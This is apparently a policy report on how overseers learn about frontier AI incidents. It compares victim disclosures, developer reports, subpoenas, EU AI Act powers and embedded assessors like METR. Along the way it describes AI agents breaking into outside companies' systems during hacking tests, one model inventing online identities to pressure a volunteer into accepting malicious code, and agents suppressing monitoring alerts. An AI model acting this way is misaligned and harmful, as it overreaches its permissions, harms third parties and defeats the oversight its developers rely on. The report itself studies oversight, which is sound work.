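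The British case began on 28 July, when security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped the tests within an hour and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so this wasn't an escape, but they used that access to target real people. In the worst case, a model invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

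Meta's case reached the public through the press. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed people who knew about the incident, and Meta then confirmed it, as Fortune (2026) reported. Meta didn't name the victim, and Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies during tests in May, according to a report that Willison (2026) quoted.

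| Developer of the models | When it happened | How it came to light | When the public learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face noticed the attack | 16 July, and the source on 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April onwards | Anthropic searched its records | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic gathered files for METR | 9 September |
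| Anthropic and OpenAI, in British tests | 25–28 July | AISI's monitoring raised an alert | 4 August |
| Meta | Unclear | People with knowledge of it spoke to a reporter | Early August |
| Google | May | Unclear | September |

Anthropic is the only company known to have searched because of another company's disclosure. Meta and Google may have done the same, or they may have heard from Irregular, the contractor involved in all three companies' tests. Irregular had started its own investigation by the end of July. A rule requiring testing contractors to report containment failures could cover several developers at once. But it wouldn't have helped until someone looked at the records, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had realised that the tests were connected to the internet.

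### Comparing the channels

These events allow an unusual comparison, because several channels dealt with similar failures within a few weeks. But the cases are not independent. One contractor was involved in three companies' cases, and after 21 July developers and reporters all had a reason to look for more. The cases also all involved hacking tests, which can leave a victim to raise the alarm, whereas a developer hiding a bad result on a biological weapons test would not. And comparing known incidents cannot show how many are still unknown.

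| Channel | Coverage | Timeliness | Candour | Checkability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victim's disclosure | Low | High | High | High |
| Developers' publications | Medium | Mixed | Medium | Low |
| Government testers' publication | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Assessors invited into OpenAI | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Leak to the press | Low | Unclear | Medium | Low |
| Reports filed under AI laws | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None for the public |

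Victims' reports score low on coverage because most victims may not notice an incident. Of the three organisations whose experience is on record, only Hugging Face noticed, and its attackers were much more active than Anthropic's models. Developers can find far more incidents by searching their own files, but they choose what to publish. OpenAI had published only about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to California's investigators.

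Public incident databases were barely a separate channel, since they followed the news. The OECD's automated monitor appears to have recorded the Meta case twice on the same day. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) treats changes to the victim's systems as harm, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes the incident as causing no damage.

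With one exception, the longest known delays came before the companies discovered the incidents. Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. The fourth went unnoticed for around seven months. OpenAI disclosed its agents' link to the attack the day after finding it. The exception is the warning that OpenAI's staff saw in late May, which the company didn't disclose for three months. Requiring developers to monitor tests and search old transcripts might bring information out sooner than a shorter reporting deadline, which would do little about incidents that nobody has noticed.

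AISI was candid about its own embarrassing failure, publishing it within a week and admitting that it hadn't updated its precautions as models improved. Developers were more candid than a cynic might expect, but their first accounts were consistently milder than their later ones. An overseer who stopped reading in July would have thought that OpenAI caught the problem promptly and that Anthropic's models had mostly made an honest mistake.

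Separate records of the same event provided the strongest check. OpenAI and Hugging Face could match credentials and server names across two sets of logs, so a false claim by either company about the break-in would have been risky. No outsider holds a matching record of what OpenAI's staff saw in May. Anthropic partly solved this problem by publishing the transcript from the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried it most, so other researchers can read what the model did and judge the company's explanation for themselves.

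## What do regulators get when they demand information?

Regulators who demand information from a company tend to get only part of it, late, and then have to fight for the rest. California's investigation of OpenAI has produced a count of more than 80 losses of control during testing, but the state says the company won't give details of all of them. The power to demand records still matters because it covers records that only the company has. For example, a court can order OpenAI to produce its records of what its staff saw in May 2026.

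### Subpoenas and FTC orders

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. American officials can usually issue one during an investigation, without suing anyone or persuading a judge that a company did something wrong. The company's lawyers tell staff to stop deleting relevant records, then negotiate over how much the company has to search. Arguing with the agency can often gain the company months. If officials aren't satisfied with what they get, they can ask a court to order the company to comply, and a company that defies the court risks punishment for contempt.

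Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena on 20 August 2026 under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* describes 16 requests, which cover the Hugging Face break-in and any other time an OpenAI model entered a computer system without permission. OpenAI had until 14 September to produce the documents, a searchable list of anything it withheld as legally privileged, and a notarised statement that it had concealed nothing. The subpoena states no penalty for ignoring it. None of the requests mentions Alabama's consumers, so OpenAI could argue that the state had exceeded its powers. OpenAI's reply does not appear to be public.

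The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, can demand information in two ways. When it suspects unfair or deceptive conduct, it can send a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and sworn testimony. It can also use section 6(b) of the FTC Act to make companies answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. These studies are slow. For example, the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to OpenAI, Anthropic and three large technology companies about their investments and partnerships in January 2024, and its staff published a report about a year later.

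The FTC's investigation of safety incidents became public on 30 September 2026, the day after developers signed their voluntary pact at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) gives more details from an unnamed person familiar with the investigation. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations, which might hold records that the developers don't.

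### The EU's powers

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act give officials access to the model as well as its documents, which is more than most American regulators have. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request the technical documents the Act already requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Before the request is sent, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, where the two sides can settle what officials need.

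Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. A developer that refuses faces the Act's usual maximum fine.

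The Commission has been able to use both powers since 2 August 2026. As of early December, there seems to be no public record of it using either on a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to announce a request. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release, so the Commission might struggle to demand access to the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

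| Tool | What officials can demand | Usable since | Known use on frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State subpoena | Documents, and often testimony | Long before frontier AI | OpenAI, by Alabama and California in 2026 |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Documents, written answers and testimony | 1980 | OpenAI in 2023 and 2026, Anthropic in 2026 |
| FTC section 6(b) order | Written answers for a study | 1914 | OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024; OpenAI, Google's parent, Meta and xAI in 2025 |
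| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Documents and other information | August 2026 | None known |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access to the model | August 2026 | None known |

### California's case against OpenAI

The office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had already spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plans to restructure. Its statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), announced concessions that included a commitment to prioritise safety. In September 2026 the office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and on 30 September it served OpenAI with a subpoena.

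By then, 11 weeks had passed since the attack and five since OpenAI had published its technical report. The public already knew roughly what had happened at Hugging Face, but much less about other incidents. On the day of the subpoena, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Some models had bypassed an organisation's security, and others had harmed its website or might have made a service unavailable.

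Bonta sued on 16 November. In the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The office says its subpoenas produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that those messages described only selected incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, the subpoenas produced little that would help an engineer work out why the agents kept escaping.

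OpenAI disputes the state's portrayal of it. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with the office and would continue to share information. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. Those reports are a contribution, but in the quoted reply he doesn't say whether the company withheld the full set of incidents, or why.

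The allegations are untested in court. The state makes them "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning that its lawyers think they are true but may not have direct proof. The state sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and a large company can easily take longer than that to search its records, remove privileged material and hand over the rest, so an incomplete response by then doesn't prove obstruction. A flat refusal to list the incidents would be much harder to defend, and the court may have to decide whether the company refused or just needed more time.

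The number of incidents is harder to dispute, because the state says it came from OpenAI. The public learned it from the lawsuit. An investigation can stay confidential for years, so a demand often informs the public only when officials sue or publish a report. Suing also gives the state a stronger way to get information, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that withholds information.

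California wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the penalty is $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for either. A court could instead count every customer OpenAI misled, which would make the total far larger. The court order is probably the bigger threat, since it could slow the company's testing.

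The state built part of its case on what OpenAI had chosen to publish. It alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring promised in its safety framework. Boone reports that Bonta also cited an October report in which OpenAI said it had found that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Using published disclosures this way helps enforcement, but it gives developers another reason to say less in their next report.

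### How Cruise left out the most important fact

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, gave several regulators an incomplete account of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate.

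| Authority | What Cruise first told it | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA, the road safety regulator | A briefing and a written report on 3 October, neither of which mentioned the dragging | $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024 |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A meeting on 3 October, with a video but no spoken mention of the dragging | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
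| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call on 3 October, in which Cruise said the car had stopped after the impact | $112,500 penalty in June 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | Nothing directly; it prosecuted over the report to NHTSA | $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024 |

Cruise and the DMV disagree about what the department saw on 3 October. Cruise said it had played the whole video, but the DMV said the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Staff had decided to rely on the video instead of describing what it showed, so nobody pointed out the dragging.

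The DMV discovered the omission when another government agency told it about the dragging. It asked Cruise for the full footage, received it on 13 October and suspended the permits 11 days later. The Public Utilities Commission had asked for the video on 5 October, and Cruise sent it on 19 October, the last day allowed. Both demands worked because officials asked for a specific recording that Cruise couldn't deny having.

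Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. The written report mostly described real events but left out the most serious part of the crash, so an official who checked each sentence might have found little wrong with it.

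The financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, less than 0.1% of the roughly $2.7 billion that General Motors lost on Cruise in 2023. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped all driverless operations in the US within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. The DMV could do this much damage because Cruise needed its permission to operate.

### Government testing by agreement

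British and American government testers can learn things about a model that no document contains, but they need the company's consent. Neither AISI, the British testing institute, nor its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the power to order a company to hand over a model. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

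Such access can go well beyond what customers get. Testers have worked with unreleased models and early versions of safeguards against misuse, sometimes with detailed help from the developer's staff. In 2025 CAISI found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A subpoena would have taken much longer to get the same result. But testers don't normally get access to emails, staff complaints or logs of past tests, so they could study GPT-5.6 Sol for weeks without learning that OpenAI's staff had ignored an alert about it.

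The institutes may publish less than they know. In May 2024 AISI reported results for five models from major developers but identified them only by colour. It later published reports with its American counterpart that named the models, including one on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Outsiders generally can't see the detailed terms of the testing agreements, so they can't tell which findings a company could keep out of a report.

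If a company declines, the institutes can't fine it. They can test the product after release, or download the model if the company has made its weights available. In 2025, CAISI downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published a critical report that named them and found them much easier to hijack than American ones. Testers who don't need a company's cooperation can be blunter about its product than those who want early access to its next model.

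The European Commission could demand similar access under Article 92, and could fine a developer that refused. Voluntary testing is still faster, since the developer's engineers have no reason to send every question through a lawyer. But a developer could withdraw from voluntary testing just when it had found something alarming, and the institutes might never learn why.

### What makes a demand useful

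A regulator needs a clue to know what to ask for. The DMV knew to ask Cruise for the rest of the video because another agency had mentioned the dragging. Alabama's lawyers drew on OpenAI's blog post and on a Reuters report that models had left notes apparently meant for future versions of themselves. They then asked about any other intrusion, without a time limit. This was sensible, because the first incident to become public may not be the worst. Members of the public also need a clue when they file freedom-of-information requests, but a regulator can at least make a broad request and expect an answer.

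Officials also need staff who understand what they receive. Even the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack needed an AI model's help to read the transcripts. A state lawyer with the same files might not know which missing log to ask for next. Alabama's request for everything related to ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests, suggests that someone in the office had read the technical accounts closely. The Commission's power to appoint outside experts could help, if it can find experts who don't depend on the developers for work.

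Deadlines are more useful for short, specific requests. Cruise could find one video in a day, so its two-week deadline was generous. No developer could properly answer 16 open-ended requests in the 25 days that Alabama allowed. A regulator could ask for a list of incidents within a week, then set later deadlines for records of the most serious ones.

A demand for records is no help if the records no longer exist. American companies must generally preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and the 15 states that wrote to OpenAI on 3 August warned of court sanctions if it didn't. But that duty may start after routine deletion has removed the logs of an incident nobody noticed. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August only because it still had the transcripts. A rule requiring developers to keep test logs for several years would therefore make every later demand more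 useful. Alabama's lawyers also guarded against changes to the public record by defining the incident as OpenAI's blog post described it on 6 August.

Finally, a company has to face worse consequences for hiding the information than for handing it over. The fines alone would hardly have worried a company with Cruise's budget, but the DMV could take its cars off the road. Frontier developers hold no equivalent permit that American regulators could withdraw. The EU comes closer, since Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

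### The companies' objections

Companies reasonably complain that these demands take a lot of time. OpenAI faced overlapping investigations by Alabama, California and the FTC, each with its own definitions and deadlines. The engineers who can best explain an incident are often the ones who have to fix its causes. Regulators could reduce the burden by sharing one set of documents. The complaint is much weaker when the demand is for a basic list of incidents. OpenAI must have had some record to tell California that there had been more than 80, and adding the date, model and affected organisation to each entry shouldn't take months.

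Legal privilege protects confidential communications in which a company seeks advice from its lawyers. Without it, staff might be afraid to tell a lawyer that something had gone wrong. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so an alert that reached OpenAI's on-call staff in June doesn't become privileged because someone later emailed it to the legal department. But a company can have its lawyers run the whole internal investigation, which may keep the most useful analysis of the causes from officials. Cruise chose to publish its law firm's findings at a time when it badly needed to win back regulators' trust.

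The need for secrecy is a good reason to control who reads the information. Incident records can contain working attack methods, victims' names and details of unreleased models, and a state office may not be equipped to protect them from foreign spies. But the FTC must keep material it obtains through investigative demands confidential, and the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code. Officials could read the most dangerous material at the company's offices without taking copies. With these protections, a company would find it hard to justify withholding an incident from investigators altogether, though it could still justify removing passwords or a victim's name.

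Some demands could also hurt the people regulators most need to hear from. Alabama asked OpenAI to identify everyone who had raised a safety concern about any model test. Investigators would want to speak to these employees, and the 15 states had asked the company not to retaliate against whistleblowers. But to comply, OpenAI would have to list its own internal critics, and other employees might keep quiet to stay off any future list. Alabama could have first asked for the concerns and their dates, with names removed, and given employees a private way to contact its investigators.

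## What do assessors inside a company see that outsiders do not?

Assessors inside a company can read evidence that it omits from its public reports, and this evidence sometimes changes their view of the risk. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the dangers from its own models. METR had read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

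### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

Until recently, outside testers often received a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alert. Apollo tests models for a living and wanted embedded access, so it has an interest in this argument, but the failures of summer 2026 support the argument.

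For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR needed the companies' approval for what it disclosed, but it could say whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise.

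Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving this access to six METR staff, who use company equipment and internal tools in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information but can't veto its reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Both get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

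OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | An important limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or other evidence, to publish what employees say |
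| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

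Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December and a fuller assessment intended for 2027. It describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak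 to other employees.

These limits could hide the sort of problem that came before the Hugging Face attack, when the leaders handling one incident didn't know about an earlier warning that other staff had seen. An assessor with a list of approved contacts might have spoken only to people who hadn't heard about the warning either, but with access to search Slack, they might have found it without knowing whom to ask.

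OpenAI's principles also include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but much less for a finding that managers ignored a safety rule.

### What METR found in the fuller reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives several reasons why its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. It argues that they probably aren't very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. If one of these arguments failed, the others might still hold.

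*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR using the report's fuller internal version. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

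This disagreement matters even though METR and Anthropic reached the same conclusion. Safeguards that work may also protect people from the next model, but if a model is safe only because it can't do much damage, that protection could disappear with the next upgrade. The withheld examples are relevant because they gave METR less reason to rely on monitoring. Readers of the review know that this evidence was unfavourable, but they can't see it to judge how serious it was.

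The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, without the access METR staff received later, so they couldn't check Anthropic's description of its monitoring against the logs. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

METR had much more information when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and read internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain,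 and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the earlier rate.

The public and private versions of the August report also described the speed-up differently. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but still called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording is accurate for 1.97, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

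The exact figure matters because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

Inside access can also expose ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to reveal much. METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later tests and experience with the model supported it.

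Sometimes a company finds a problem while preparing for an assessor, as Anthropic did with the January break-in. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report weaknesses they found in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

### Inspectors with legal powers

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. The bank examiners have much stronger powers. Those from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, can by law examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and a bank can't remove them for findings it dislikes.

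The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. Its rules require the operator to give them free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. OpenAI's assessors, by contrast, have to ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether they get it.

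The accidents that resident inspectors prevent are hard to count, because problems fixed early seldom attract attention. The inspectors' failures are better documented. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. GAO found in 2004 that resident inspectors had known about clogged air filters and acid deposits on the lid, but hadn't fully reported them to colleagues because they didn't understand that these could signal serious damage.

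Bank examiners have missed large problems too. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the "London Whale" trades lost the bank more than $6 billion. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left data on the trades out of its routine reports to the OCC. The examiners relied on the bank's own reports to learn which trades to look at, so working on site didn't help them much.

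Examiners can also see a problem without getting the bank to fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank act. METR has even less power over Anthropic, since it can publish criticism but can't order changes.

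Inspectors who spend years with the same people may start to share their views. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to investigate its failings. He found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to banks. Several people he interviewed spoke of "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

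Regulators try to prevent this by rotating staff. Nuclear inspectors can generally stay at one site for no more than seven years, and bank regulators rotate their senior examiners, typically after about five. A senior examiner must also wait a year after leaving government before working for a bank they recently oversaw. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But few people know how to assess frontier models, so evaluators would find it harder to rotate staff than a regulator with thousands of employees would.

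### Access that the company can end

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Government testers in Britain and America share this weakness because they also depend on developers' consent. An assessor in this position has to consider whether a developer might refuse future assessments after a harsh report.

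Public attention may discourage a company from throwing an assessor out. Anthropic announced METR's access publicly, so people would notice if it ended and would probably suspect the worst. Publicity is a weaker deterrent to narrowing access gradually, because the public might never hear about it. Assessors' access at OpenAI had shrunk before the assessments began. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements but says they don't meet Altman's September pledge.

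Under its terms, Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which offers some protection against undisclosed restrictions. If OpenAI refused to show it the results of a particular test, readers would at least learn that the test existed. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the organisation under review.

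### Who chooses the assessor?

An assessor that depends on a company for income has a reason to judge it leniently. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each staff member involved. Goodfire has closer commercial ties, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

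An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Industrial plants there had been hiring and paying their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a trial covering 473 plants. Some plants kept the old system, while the others got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team rechecked some of the readings. In 2013 the researchers reported that auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to say falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and that the plants they audited cut their pollution.

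Refusing payment removes one pressure on METR, but Anthropic still chose METR as a reviewer. Gyges also points out that METR staff have friends at AI companies and work alongside some of those companies' employees at a research centre, ties that METR itself discloses. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's reviews are the best answer to this objection, since all three published between May and November criticised Anthropic's evidence or disputed part of its reasoning. That makes outright capture unlikely, but it can't rule out subtler restraint, like the caution that METR and Redwood's researchers admitted to when editing their Hugging Face analysis.

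California has tried to address the quality of auditors through two laws. SB 813 provides for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors. This could help outsiders tell serious auditors from lenient ones. But both laws let developers decide whether to hire an auditor, so a company with something to hide can choose not to. The compulsory testing that California's government proposed in November would close that gap if legislators passed it.

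### Trusting a redacted report

Even an honest and independent assessor may be unable to show the public its evidence. METR said Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for estimating the research speed-up. Readers know in general terms how METR reached its figure but can't check the most important steps.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues that researchers don't yet have settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an assessor's judgement shouldn't be final. If the evidence were public, outside scientists could spot mistakes, and other companies could copy safety measures that worked. It would also be easier to tell which assessors do good work.

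Anthropic cites misuse and commercial secrecy as reasons for not publishing everything, but a company could also use these reasons to hide embarrassing results. Apollo's agreement addresses this by barring OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports such a finding, which would leave readers unable to check it.

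Both METR and Apollo can say when redactions affect their conclusions, so readers can tell whether a report is missing a few trade secrets or most of its evidence. Transluce has the same right, but it is also barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which is harder to work around. If Transluce found that one of those models was deceiving OpenAI's staff, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

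Bank examiners' reports are even more secret than Transluce's findings, since banks generally can't publish them and regulators seldom do. But those reports go to an agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour, while Transluce's unredacted findings go to OpenAI's own foundation.

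## How can the channels be combined so that one covers another's gaps?

Overseers can catch more by pairing channels that fail for different reasons. A developer can leave a break-in out of its filed reports, but it can't stop the victim from publicly disclosing it, as Hugging Face did. A system card and a confidential summary make a weaker pair, because the same company writes both and would probably leave the same information out of both.

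### Which channel suits which information?

| What overseers need to know | Best channel | How it usually fails | What would expose the failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | Government testing before release, with published results | The developer supplies a weaker version or stops cooperating | Repeat tests on the released model |
| Strength of safeguards | Assessors with standing access | The developer limits which records and staff they see | A published list of the requests it refused |
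| Incidents with a victim | Reports filed by the developer | The developer doesn't notice, or decides the incident is too minor | Reports from victims |
| Near misses | Confidential reports from staff | Staff are afraid, or don't think the event counts | Random checks of test logs |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Summaries filed on fixed dates | The developer leaves out a model it hasn't assessed | Assessors with standing access |
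| Security of model weights | Confidential audit against a named standard | The auditor checks policies but not actual defences | Filed reports of thefts and attempted thefts |
| Departures from the company's own rules | Protected reports from staff | The few people who know are afraid to speak | A regulator's demand for the records behind a decision |

Nobody appears to have tested these pairings, so they are judgements based on how each channel has performed on its own.

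Finding near misses depends on staff because automated monitors fail to detect many problems. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. But a low number of staff reports could mean either that little went wrong or that nobody spoke up.

A random check can help tell which. Suppose a developer ran 100,000 tests in a year and its staff reported 40 near misses. An official picks 500 of those tests at random, and experts who read the logs find five near misses. That rate of 1% suggests about 1,000 near misses in total, of which staff reported roughly 4%. With only five finds, the true total could easily be 400 or 2,000, but both are far more than 40.

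Random checks are much worse at finding rare events than common ones. Anthropic's July review found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. If each happened in a single run, a random sample of 500 would have had about a 1% chance of including any of them. To find incidents like these, someone has to search all the logs or wait for a victim to complain.

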